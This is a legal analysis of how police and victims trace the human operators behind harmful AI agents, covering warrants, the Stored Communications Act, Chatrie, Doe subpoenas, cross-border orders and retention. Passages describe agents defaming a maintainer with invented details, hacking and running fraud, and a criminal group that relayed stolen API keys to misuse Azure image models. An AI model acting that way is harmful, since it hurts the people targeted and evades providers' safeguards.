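The police start by sending the host a preservation order. If the host has many European customers or advertises to them, it should have a representative in the EU who must accept the order. A Belgian prosecutor then orders the host to produce the customer's details and login addresses within ten days. The name turns out to be false, but one login came from a home connection in France. A second order gives the French internet company ten days to produce the name and address of the person who pays for the line. If everyone meets the deadlines, the police have a suspect in about three weeks without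 contacting the model provider.

The Regulation covers only services offered in the EU, and its preamble rules out access to data unrelated to services "offered to the user in the Union". The host's one possible objection is that the Regulation does not cover the account, which it could argue if the customer had logged in from Brazil. If the host had never sold to Europeans, the police would have needed help from Singapore's government and might have waited many months for the first useful record.

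To see the files on the server, the police need a judge's order. The articles in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* (2018) also require them to notify the country where the host's representative is, which then has ten days to object. The police don't have to give this notice if both the crime and the suspect's home are in Belgium, but this suspect seems to live in France. When the files arrive, they contain an API key that leads to the US model provider.

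The police can ask that company to volunteer the account holder's details. They can also ask US authorities for an urgent preservation request, since both countries belong to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime that set up a round-the-clock network for such requests. (If the provider were OpenAI and the customer lived in France, they would have to deal with OpenAI Ireland. Its policy requires foreign agencies to go through Irish legal process in most cases.)

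Obtaining the prompts will probably require mutual legal assistance. A Belgian judge could try a production order instead, but the provider could reply that the Regulation doesn't cover its API. It could also object that the Stored Communications Act forbids the disclosure. The order would then be on hold while a Belgian court weighed the two countries' interests.

The US preservation request lasts 90 days and the renewal another 90, or about six months. If the assistance request takes the average ten months, the provider could delete the prompts about four months before the warrant arrives, unless it agrees to keep them longer. The police would still have the name they obtained in the first three weeks, but they might have lost the best evidence of whether that person told the agent to break in.

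## The third-party doctrine and searches without a suspect

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment can require police to get a warrant even where the Stored Communications Act doesn't. If the Act turns out not to cover model providers, the Fourth Amendment will be the main obstacle to a prosecutor who seeks an agent's prompts with only a subpoena.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967, the Supreme Court has held that the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a judge. The judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must specify what the police may search. If getting a record isn't a search, the Fourth Amendment requires neither a warrant nor probable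 cause.

Many company records fall outside the Fourth Amendment because of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose the Amendment's protection for information they voluntarily give to a company.

### Bank slips and dialled numbers

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court traced the doctrine to two cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents got a suspected bootlegger's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records. The Court reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the banks would pass it on to the government.

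In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the police were trying to trace an anonymous caller who had robbed a woman and was now threatening her by phone. They had a suspect, and at their request the phone company recorded the numbers he dialled, without a warrant. The Court allowed this because people know they have to give the phone company a number to make a call, and so accept the risk that the police will learn it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) summarises the reasoning.

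If courts applied these cases strictly, almost nothing an agent sends to a model provider would have constitutional protection, because the operator chooses to send the prompts and the provider stores them.

### Carpenter and Chatrie

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search because location records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques or phone numbers do, and because people don't share them in any ordinary sense. A phone creates them whenever it connects, and hardly anyone can do without a phone. The Court called its ruling narrow and left Miller and Smith in place.

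Chatrie began with an armed robbery in May 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He had seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, but the police couldn't identify him. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google had an optional service, Location History, that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres and worked in three steps:

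1. Google supplied location data, without names, for 19 users who had been in the circle within half an hour of the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of them and got two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. She replied that two hours of data can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment has never required an intrusion to reach a minimum size.

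The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, because Chatrie had switched the service on and about two-thirds of Google's account holders had not. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly pressed users to turn it on and had warned some that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. Almost everything people do on a phone involves opting in to something, and in her view they don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. This comparison is probably the part of the opinion that matters most for prompts.

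Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would scrap both the privacy test and the third-party doctrine. He asked whether the majority meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial". He considered the data Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it.

Justice Alito, in the main dissent, thought the case should be decided under Miller. He reasoned that Chatrie had let Google use his location for its own business, including advertising, and so took the risk that Google would share it with the police. Alito asked how the majority could protect location data but not bank records, which can reveal just as much. He also asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the third-party doctrine still covers all of these, but doubted that this would last.

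The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the warrant was valid. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit must decide whether each step had probable cause and was specific enough. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third steps unlawful because the warrant gave no criteria for choosing users. The police first asked for more data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted.

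Chatrie himself may gain nothing from the ruling because of the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence if the police reasonably relied on a warrant that later proves invalid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), this exception will probably apply. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants because it has kept Location History on users' devices since July 2025.

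### The records an agent leaves

The table applies these cases to a demand for the records of an account that the police have already identified.

| Record | Constitutional protection | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber name | Settled: none | It ends the anonymity of everything the account has done | The customer typed it in so that the company would have it |
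| Payment data | Settled: none | Card records can now reveal as much about a life as location data | Miller was about bank records and is still law |
| Network address | Probably none, but less certain since Chatrie | It can show roughly where a person was | Any computer has to send it to the services it contacts |
| API call times | Open, probably none | They build up automatically over months, like cell-site records | They resemble dialled numbers, and an agent's hours say little about its operator's |
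| Prompts | Open, probably protected | They resemble emails and documents stored with a company | The operator sends them to the company itself, for an optional service |
| Tool outputs | Open, probably the same as prompts | They often include the operator's own files and messages | Many are public web pages or other people's data |

Federal appeals courts have generally refused to extend Carpenter to network addresses. In 2020, for example, the Eleventh Circuit held that investigators didn't need a warrant to get a user's email address and network addresses from the messaging app Kik. Chatrie gives defendants a better argument, because Google used network addresses as one source for working out location, and the government can no longer argue that a short period of location data is exempt.

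The argument is strongest for logins from an operator's own phone. Six months of IP addresses from those logins might show when the person was at home, at work or in a hotel, while a rented server's address shows only where the server is. The logins that would most help investigators find the operator therefore also have the best claim to protection.

As of May 2026, no federal court had decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that Chatrie undercuts the government's main argument that users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will be more likely to protect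 material the more users treat it as their own or the more it reveals about their personal lives.

A chatbot diary easily meets this description. API traffic is a harder case, because Kagan wrote about phones and the ordinary things people do with them, and few people call a model from a rented server. The provider also checks prompts for misuse, which may weaken the claim to protection. But email companies scan messages for spam, and the 2010 appeals court ruling that protected stored email held that a provider's ability to access messages doesn't by itself remove the protection.

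Gorsuch's property test could lead to a different answer. *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a law review note, argues that the data targeted by reverse warrants counts as a person's "papers". Customers own their inputs and outputs under OpenAI's terms of service, which supports this argument. However, they can't edit the company's abuse monitoring logs the way Chatrie could edit his Location History.

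### When a machine wrote the prompt

An agent's software assembles most of its prompts from the instruction file, earlier messages and the result of the last command, often while the operator is asleep. The agent has no Fourth Amendment rights, so a court would have to decide whether the operator has any in text that no human wrote and perhaps none read.

Whether a machine wrote a record probably doesn't matter much by itself. Google's software recorded Location History in the background, even after users had deleted the app they had used to turn it on. The cell-site records in Carpenter were also automatic, and most phone users didn't know they existed. The Court protected both kinds of records because of what they revealed about a person.

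The government could argue that an agent's prompts reveal much less. In the furniture fraud, they would mostly be about sofas and the people selling them. But an agent that manages someone's email and appointments sends the provider the things that Kagan listed as private. The police can't know which kind of prompts they will get until they read them, and Kagan wrote that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what it finds. Under this reasoning, it would be hard to protect the email agent's prompts without also protecting the fraud agent's.

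The same reasoning probably covers tool outputs, which are in the same logs, though stolen data may be an exception. Alito notes that defendants can't rely on other people's privacy rights, so an operator would have a weak objection to the police reading a victim's stolen files, but could still object to a search of the account that contained them.

### Searches that start without a suspect

In agent cases, the police often have no account to ask about, only a piece of text and a time. In a reverse search, they start from an event or a phrase and ask a provider which accounts match it. Police adopted the method quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant, a reverse search by place and time, in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

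A keyword warrant is the closest established equivalent to a search of prompts. Police use it to find out from a search engine company who looked up a particular term, such as the address of a house that later burned down. Google searches billions of daily search records for the term, and longer queries that contain it also count as matches. Google first gives the police the matches without account details, and they may need a second warrant to get the names.

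Two state supreme courts have upheld the use of evidence from such warrants, for different reasons. In People v. Seymour (2023), police investigating a fatal house fire in Colorado got from Google five network addresses that had been used to search for the house in the two weeks before the fire. The court treated this as a search under the state constitution. The defendant objected that Google had to go through its whole database, but the court found the scope reasonable because the search terms filtered out nearly everyone. The court assumed, without deciding, that the warrant lacked probable cause against him as an individual, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

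In Commonwealth v. Kurtz (2025), police in Pennsylvania identified a rapist by asking who had searched for his victim's address in the week of the crime. The lead opinion held that people have no expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches, because they choose to press "Enter" and could use a library or the telephone instead. *Reverse Keyword Warrants Face Privacy Tests* (2026), a news digest, reports that the judges split on the reasoning. Chatrie, decided six months later, makes the lead opinion look weak because Kagan refused to treat ordinary phone use as a voluntary disclosure just because people could avoid it.

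The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is much more hostile to reverse searches. In 2024 it held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search authority the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Google had to search 592 million accounts, and the police had no idea whom they were looking for. The court said the small number of results didn't make the warrant valid, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

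#### The 2025 ChatGPT warrant

Brewster (2025) reported in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* that the warrant for the child abuse site administrator's account was the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators had been trying to identify the man since 2019 and suspected him of helping to run at least 15 hidden sites, according to heise's *Precedent*.

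The warrant described the account by what its user had typed around 18 April 2025, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The Congressional Research Service reports that the warrant ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, login credentials, session histories and network addresses for that month.

The investigators identified the man mainly from his own remarks. He had told an undercover investigator that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* adds that he described being too heavy for a military job and then losing weight, and that recruiters confirmed this about an applicant. The case is therefore good evidence that a judge will approve a search for a prompt, but much weaker evidence that the police need one. An agent's operator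 may never chat with an investigator, so a prompt search could matter more in tracing one.

#### Ohm and Pfefferkorn

Pfefferkorn considered the 2025 warrant properly narrow but worries about later ones. A keyword warrant for everyone who searched for a street address can catch party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza, and a warrant for a common prompt could likewise catch uninvolved people. Prosecutors could also shop around for a judge willing to approve such a warrant. OpenAI's response to the 2025 warrant suggests that it can search for a prompt across accounts, so the company could presumably list everyone who had entered that prompt. In her later lecture, Pfefferkorn urged AI companies to refuse overbroad demands and warned that geofence warrants had multiplied once Google started complying with them.

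Ohm (2026), in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act*, argues that reverse searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment and that the Act probably doesn't authorise them. He wants Congress to ban them by default and initially allow only geofence warrants, for serious crimes and only when necessary. A judge would supervise the process, and the law would cap how many people a company could name. Under this proposal, police couldn't order a provider to search prompts for a phrase, however distinctive.

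### A planted string compared with a geofence

Suppose the police send an agent a message containing a long random code, then get a warrant ordering a model provider to find the account that received it. Sending the message is probably not a search, since undercover officers are free to talk to suspects. (A planted file that secretly reported back from the operator's own computer would be harder to justify without a warrant.)

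A search for a random code would return much narrower results than the geofence in Chatrie. The geofence produced 19 people whose only known connection to the robbery was being nearby. The code should produce only an account whose software had read the message. The police would have no list to narrow down, so Jackson's objection to officers choosing the names would mostly disappear. Probable cause would also be easier to show, because the police would have sent the code to the agent they were investigating.

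The search itself wouldn't be narrower in the same way, because the provider would have to check the prompts of every customer active at the time, and prompts can be more private than an hour of someone's movements. The search would probably be acceptable under the Colorado court's reasoning, because the code filters out everyone else, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably make the warrant a general warrant, even if the search found exactly one account. Chatrie doesn't settle which approach is right. The Colorado approach seems better suited to an exact code, because the police learn almost nothing about anyone else when a computer compares strings and reports a single match.

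Searches for markers of style and meaning are much harder to defend. A search that returns a hundred innocent sessions leaves the police to choose among them, as they did in Chatrie. A judge could reduce this problem by fixing the time window and the number of matching signals in advance, and by requiring a second warrant before the provider releases any names. In a Minnesota geofence case, a detective got a second warrant before asking Google for names. The exclusionary rule, which can keep unlawfully obtained evidence out of a trial, would do little for innocent customers, because prosecutors would never charge them.

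The breadth of the search also depends on where the police plant the code. If they put it on a public page about abortion or a protest, the search could identify everyone whose AI assistant had read the page. That would effectively be a keyword warrant, and using a unique code would not narrow it.

### If the provider searches voluntarily

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. If Scott Shambaugh had asked a model provider to search its logs for his text, and the company had done so to enforce its own rules, the operator of MJ Rathbun would have had no Fourth Amendment objection. The company could also have suspended the account.

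A police request can turn a provider's search into a government search. Gorsuch points out that a private company's search counts as the government's own if the company acts as its instrument, and he applied this to Google's first pass through its users' data. Courts generally consider who prompted the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. A search that a provider runs after one informal request from a detective might or might not count as a government search. A government-backed portal like the one for tracing robocalls, with a legal duty to answer within 24 hours, would very probably make it one.

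If the provider's search really is voluntary and identifies a matching account, the police can subpoena the account holder's name and avoid the dispute over reverse warrants. If the Stored Communications Act covers the provider, the Act still limits what customer data it can volunteer, so the provider's safest course is to preserve the records and wait for legal process.

Appeals courts also disagree about what the police may look at after an automated match. Google's software flags files whose hashes match those of known child abuse images. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit let police open flagged files without a warrant even though no Google employee had viewed them, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit required a warrant. A match on a planted code shows only that an account received one message. The rest of the session could reveal much more, so the police should expect to need a warrant to read it.

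## How victims unmask an operator in civil court

Police may not have time to investigate an insulting blog post or a small fraud, and a victim can't apply for a warrant, but a victim can sue. US courts let a plaintiff file against "John Doe", a placeholder name for an unknown defendant, and then use subpoenas, which lawyers call Doe subpoenas, to identify the defendant.

### From John Doe to a name

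A plaintiff can file a federal suit for about $400, but neither side can normally demand evidence until the two have met to plan the case, and the plaintiff can't arrange a meeting with someone they can't identify. A federal court in Minnesota called this a Catch-22, according to lawyer Evan Brown's case notes in internetcases' *Tesla awarded sanctions where opposing party cited AI-generated cases in discovery briefing*.

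The way out is early discovery, which means the judge's permission to send subpoenas before that meeting. Courts grant it for good cause, and some apply a three-part test from a 1999 California case. The plaintiff has to:

- describe the defendant well enough for the court to tell that they are a real person or organisation that can be sued
- list the steps already taken to find them
- show that the suit could survive a motion to dismiss, meaning that the law would offer a remedy if the allegations were true

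An agent isn't a person or an organisation, so the plaintiff has to sue whoever ran it and persuade the judge that such a person exists. This shouldn't be hard, since somebody must have opened the agent's accounts and paid for any rented server.

Suppose an agent breaks into a small firm's email system, and the firm's log shows only the network address of a rented server. The suit might go like this:

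1. The firm sues Doe under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and gets permission to subpoena the cloud host.
2. The host notifies its customer, who has a few weeks to object. It then hands over a false name, an email address and the addresses the customer logged in from.
3. One login came from a home connection, so the firm returns to court for permission to subpoena the internet company.
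4. After another notice period, the internet company supplies the name and address of the person who pays for the line.
5. The firm amends its complaint to name that person, if it has enough evidence that they ran the agent.

The firm needs two rounds because it doesn't know which internet company to ask until the host answers. Plaintiffs can save time by approaching several companies at once. In 2020, a federal court in Washington State let a copyright owner seek early discovery from PayPal, the network company Cloudflare and several domain name registrars.

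A defamation victim usually has to sue an unidentified operator, called "Doe" in the complaint, in state court. Federal courts generally hear state-law claims only if the two sides are citizens of different states or countries, and Doe's citizenship is unknown.

#### Delays and narrow orders

In a 2023 case in Wisconsin, the victim of a cryptocurrency scam got permission to subpoena the exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Gemini. The judge told the exchanges to send a copy of the subpoena to each affected user, wait 14 days for objections, and preserve the records for at least 90 days. Two rounds like this would mean four weeks of waiting, plus the time the judge takes to rule and the companies take to search.

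The victim had also asked for social security numbers, transaction logs and correspondence, but the judge allowed only names, street addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses. An order this narrow is a problem if the account holder gave a false name, because it omits the login IP addresses needed for the next subpoena. A plaintiff tracing an agent should request those IP addresses from the start and explain why they are needed.

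Records can expire during these rounds. A plaintiff can write to a provider and ask it to keep them, but unlike a preservation request from the police, a private letter generally doesn't bind a company that isn't part of the suit.

The right to sue can expire too. California and New York give defamation victims one year to sue. California lets a plaintiff who sued a Doe defendant in time fill in the name later, but many federal courts treat naming the defendant after the deadline as a new claim filed too late.

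#### When the subscriber may be the wrong person

Courts usually allow these subpoenas even if the subscriber may be innocent. In a 2020 hacking case in New Jersey, the judge accepted that the subscriber might not be the hacker, but thought they might help identify the hacker. In 2019, a California judge let a film company learn a subscriber's name even though a neighbour had written that several people used the same wireless network.

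Another New Jersey judge took the opposite view that year and refused to let the same film company identify subscribers, partly because of the risk of naming the wrong people. A more senior judge reversed him in 2020. An innocent subscriber's main protection is a court order limiting how the plaintiff can use the name, which the Minnesota court said it could issue.

### A name but usually not the prompts

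The Stored Communications Act bars the providers it covers from disclosing content except in listed circumstances, and a civil subpoena isn't one of them. Police can get content with a warrant, but civil plaintiffs have no equivalent. The Act does let providers give other customer records to anyone outside government. A victim can therefore learn who held the account but not what that person told the agent.

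The plaintiff can try to get the prompts from the operator instead. Once the operator is a named defendant, the plaintiff can demand relevant documents, including prompts saved on the operator's computer or in their account. A judge can also order the operator to consent to disclosure, since the Act makes an exception for consent. An operator who deletes prompts after learning of the suit risks penalties, but by then the provider may have deleted its copy too.

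All this assumes that the Act covers model providers, which courts haven't settled. If it doesn't, a plaintiff could subpoena the prompts directly, subject to the usual objections about relevance and privilege.

One such subpoena, in a New York business dispute, sought OpenAI's records of the prompts that John Recchio, a defendant representing himself, had used to write his court papers, and any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed it on 4 June because the law protects material that people prepare for litigation. She adopted a Colorado court's view that a litigant can reasonably expect some privacy when using an AI tool, even though a company stores the data. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report that a Texas court had protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations on similar grounds the day before. The New York plaintiffs intend to appeal,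 according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

These rulings would do little to help an operator, because an agent's instructions to message furniture sellers aren't preparation for a lawsuit. Fischer didn't discuss the Stored Communications Act, so her decision doesn't help settle whether the Act covers OpenAI.

### How OpenAI handles civil requests

OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas and court orders from the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to the policy it published in April 2026. A plaintiff with a subpoena from another state must first have a California court adopt it. The plaintiff must then deliver it through OpenAI's registered agent, because the company refuses service by email, fax, ordinary post or customer support.

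The request should identify the product, the account, the records and the period. As with government requests, OpenAI notifies the user first where it legally can. If the user is already a defendant in the suit, OpenAI may object until the plaintiff has tried to get the data from the user.

For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the plaintiff has to serve OpenAI's Irish company in Dublin, under Irish law and the applicable treaties or EU rules. A plaintiff tracing an anonymous agent may not know where its operator lives, so they could serve the US company first, wait for an answer, and learn only that they should have served the Irish one.

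No public case from 2026 seems to involve a victim asking an AI company to name an agent's operator, though there may be unreported ones. Pfefferkorn similarly pointed out that other warrants like the 2025 ChatGPT warrant could still be under seal. Civil subpoenas in state courts often attract even less attention.

In the nearest case with a victim, a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 over a man she already knew, her ex-boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Someone harassed by an agent might want the same kind of order, which blocks the account without revealing who holds it, but they would still have to identify the account.

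### If the harm is something the agent wrote

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so courts are more careful about unmasking a critic than a hacker, but they disagree on how careful to be. The table runs from the weakest protection for Doe to the strongest.

| Test | Usual claims | What the plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|
| Good cause | Hacking, fraud | Allegations that could survive a motion to dismiss |
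| File-sharing cases | Copyright | A plausible claim, a specific request, no other way to get the name, and a need that outweighs the user's privacy |
| *Krinsky* (California, 2008) | Defamation | Evidence for each element of the claim |
| *Cahill* (Delaware, 2005) | Defamation | Notice to the speaker, and enough evidence to survive summary judgment |
| *Dendrite* (New Jersey, 2001) | Defamation | Notice, the exact words, a valid claim and evidence for each element, after which the judge weighs the speaker's rights |

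The biggest difference is that a hacking victim only has to allege a wrong that the law recognises, while a defamation victim has to produce some evidence of the wrong before knowing who committed it.

Dendrite, a software company, wanted Yahoo to identify someone who had criticised it on a message board. It lost because it couldn't show that the posts had harmed it. Digital Media Law Project's *Legal Protections for Anonymous Speech in New Jersey* lists five steps, and even a plaintiff with good evidence can lose at the last one. At that step, the opinion (reproduced by Justia) requires the judge to weigh the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need to identify the speaker.

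Delaware's highest court dropped this balancing in *Cahill*, where a town councilman wanted to identify a critic. It reasoned that plaintiffs already had to show enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge ends a case if there isn't enough evidence for a trial, and that this was protection enough. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suggested that judges should choose a test based on the kind of speech, with less protection for commercial speech. A romance scam run by an agent would get very little protection under any of these tests.

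#### Applying the tests to MJ Rathbun

Suppose Scott Shambaugh had sued the operator of MJ Rathbun for defamation and subpoenaed GitHub in California, where *Krinsky* would probably apply. He could quote the agent's exact words. The claim that he acted out of insecurity is a guess about his motives, which a court would probably treat as opinion and therefore not defamatory. The details the agent made up would be a stronger basis for his claim if any of them was damaging, because he could swear that they were false. He could cite the commenters who sided with the agent as evidence of harm.

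Shambaugh would have struggled to show fault. If a court considered him a public figure, at least within open-source software, he would have had to prove that the speaker knew the statements were false or didn't care whether they were true, and the evidence for that is in the prompts. The *Cahill* court recognised this problem and didn't require public figures to prove a speaker's state of mind before learning who the speaker is. Shambaugh would have had a reasonable chance of getting GitHub's records if one of the invented details was serious, but a poor chance if the judge read the whole post as a rant.

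The usual ways of notifying an anonymous defendant work badly when an agent runs the account. Courts often have the plaintiff post a notice where the statement appeared, or have the provider email the user. An agent that runs its own GitHub account and mailbox might read both notices, and even reply, without telling its operator. A judge could reduce this risk by having the provider also send notice to the billing contact or a phone number, if it has one.

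#### Whose speech is it?

If MJ Rathbun's operator really didn't order or read the attack, it isn't obvious that anyone's right to speak anonymously was at stake.

The argument against protection is that the tests exist for people who fear the consequences of speaking, and software has no such fear and no constitutional rights. An operator who didn't write, request or read a post loses little freedom of expression if a court treats the case like a hacking case. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

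However, the operator chose to give an agent a blog and a combative personality. People can express themselves by setting up a process without approving each result, just as someone can by hiring a columnist. Readers also have a First Amendment interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever wrote it.

There is also a practical argument, probably decisive for now, that the judge can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the post. Even Shambaugh wasn't sure after reading the operator's statement. If machine authorship removed the protection, a company that wanted to unmask a human critic could allege that a chatbot wrote the criticism. The sensible course is to apply the usual test and, in states that use *Dendrite*, to consider strong evidence of machine authorship in the final balancing.

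An operator who fights the subpoena by claiming the post as their own protected speech will find it harder to argue later that the agent acted alone. That argument may matter a great deal when the court considers liability.

### Copyright subpoenas

Copyright owners have a quicker route under section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets them get a subpoena without suing anyone. The owner sends the court a copy of a takedown notice, a draft subpoena, and a sworn statement that they will use the information only to protect their copyright. A clerk usually signs the subpoena without a judge, and an application in the early 2020s cost $47, according to TorrentFreak's *Twitter/X Might Have a New DMCA Subpoena Controversy On Its Hands*. Owners typically request names, contact details, network addresses, login times and sometimes payment records.

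This subpoena is useful if an agent copies someone's photographs or code, but it works best against the company hosting the copy. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that it can't be used against an internet company that only carries the traffic. A copyright owner who gets a home network address from the host therefore still has to file a Doe suit to identify the subscriber. The subpoena probably won't work against a model provider either, because the provider doesn't host the published copy and has nothing to take down.

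The low price also attracts people whose real complaint isn't about copyright. An anonymous Twitter user known as MoneyBags posted photographs while criticising a private-equity billionaire, and a little-known company that claimed the copyright sought a subpoena to identify the user. Twitter fought the subpoena, and a federal court in California quashed it in June 2022. Rimmer describes the ruling as touching on both fair use and the First Amendment. Someone targeted by an AI agent could try the same tactic if they owned the copyright to a photograph in the agent's post. The platform might raise the same objection, but only if it was willing to pay lawyers to defend an account that no human seemed to be using.

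### Victims outside the United States

A foreign victim can use a US law, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, to collect evidence in the United States for a case abroad. The company holding the evidence must be in the US court's district, and the applicant must have an interest in a foreign case, either one already filed or one they reasonably plan to bring. In November 2024, three South Korean entertainment companies that had already sued in South Korea used the law to seek the names of anonymous YouTubers who had allegedly defamed their K-pop groups. The California court allowed a subpoena to Google limited to identifying the channels' operators, and gave the YouTubers 30 days to contest it after Google notified them. Because many model providers and platforms are in California, a programmer in Seoul or London who was defamed by an AI agent could use the same law to seek its operator's name.

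English courts have their own remedy, the Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1973 case. A company knew that someone was importing a chemical in breach of its patent, but only the customs authority knew who. Customs had done nothing wrong, but the goods had passed through its hands, and the House of Lords ordered it to disclose the importers' names. An applicant now has to show that someone arguably committed a wrong, that the applicant needs the information to act on it, and that the respondent got mixed up in the wrongdoing and probably has the information. The court then decides whether disclosure is proportionate. The applicant normally pays the respondent's costs and can try to recover them from the wrongdoer later.

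A platform that carried an agent's defamatory post fits this description well. The provider whose model generated the text probably does too, if the applicant can show which provider it was. Since October 2022, claimants have been able to ask an English court for permission to serve such an application abroad. A US company might refuse to comply with an English order, however, so section 1782 may be the safer choice. Irish courts also make Norwich Pharmacal orders, and a claimant would probably use one to get a name from OpenAI's Irish company.

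### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft sued unnamed defendants over misuse of an AI model and later added names to the suit. The case involved an image generator rather than agents, but many of the obstacles were the same.

Microsoft says its staff found in late July 2024 that someone had stolen a customer's API key and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. The key gave access to Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. Staff revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

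Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the scheme allegedly worked. Users typed requests into a program called de3u. A relay server used stolen keys to send the requests to Azure through a Cloudflare service that hid the server's address. The relay server then saved the images on an Amazon Web Services computer in Virginia. Microsoft's records for those keys therefore led to the customers they were stolen from, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. As the model provider, Microsoft could look at its own logs without anyone's permission, but it still couldn't name the people behind the requests.

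Microsoft sued ten unidentified "Doe" defendants in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). CyberScoop reports that Microsoft knew them only by their websites and tools at the time. The court let the company seize a website central to the scheme. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help Microsoft gather evidence about the people involved and how they made money.

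The seizure also frightened the group. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the court papers became public in January, someone wrote on a message board that a member called "Fiz" had leaked his own first name on two coding sites. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and one email described a relay with more than 3,500 users.

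On 27 February 2025, ten weeks after filing, Microsoft named four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified a person in Illinois but dropped its civil claims against them without naming them, to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case. It also withheld the name of a person in Florida. Seven alleged users of the tools remained Doe defendants. Microsoft knew four of them by an alias and the other three by little more than a country.

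In its complaint, Microsoft attributes the identifications to "investigation and discovery" without specifying how much came from subpoenas and how much from frightened members. It says the members' tips helped. Those tips weaken the case as evidence that Doe subpoenas alone would identify a lone operator, who has no accomplices to inform on them. The four names are also only allegations, and Microsoft's May 2025 account of the case doesn't mention a judgment or any damages paid.

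Few victims could copy the approach. Microsoft has its own unit of investigators and lawyers, who worked on the case for months. The hacking law it used requires most private plaintiffs to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Microsoft easily met that threshold, but someone cheated in a sofa sale might not. Members of the group also posted the names, personal information and in some cases photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and a programmer suing over a blog post would be much easier to intimidate.

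## How long records are kept, and what longer retention costs

Microsoft needed ten weeks to name anyone in Storm-2139, though it could read its own logs from the first day. A victim or detective who needs another company's logs may find that the company has already deleted them. Model providers usually delete an API customer's prompts and responses within about a month, while banks keep records of a customer's identity for years. Investigators can therefore still identify the operator in an old case after the records of what the operator told the agent are gone.

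### Current retention periods

Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and responses within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a session as breaking its rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm.

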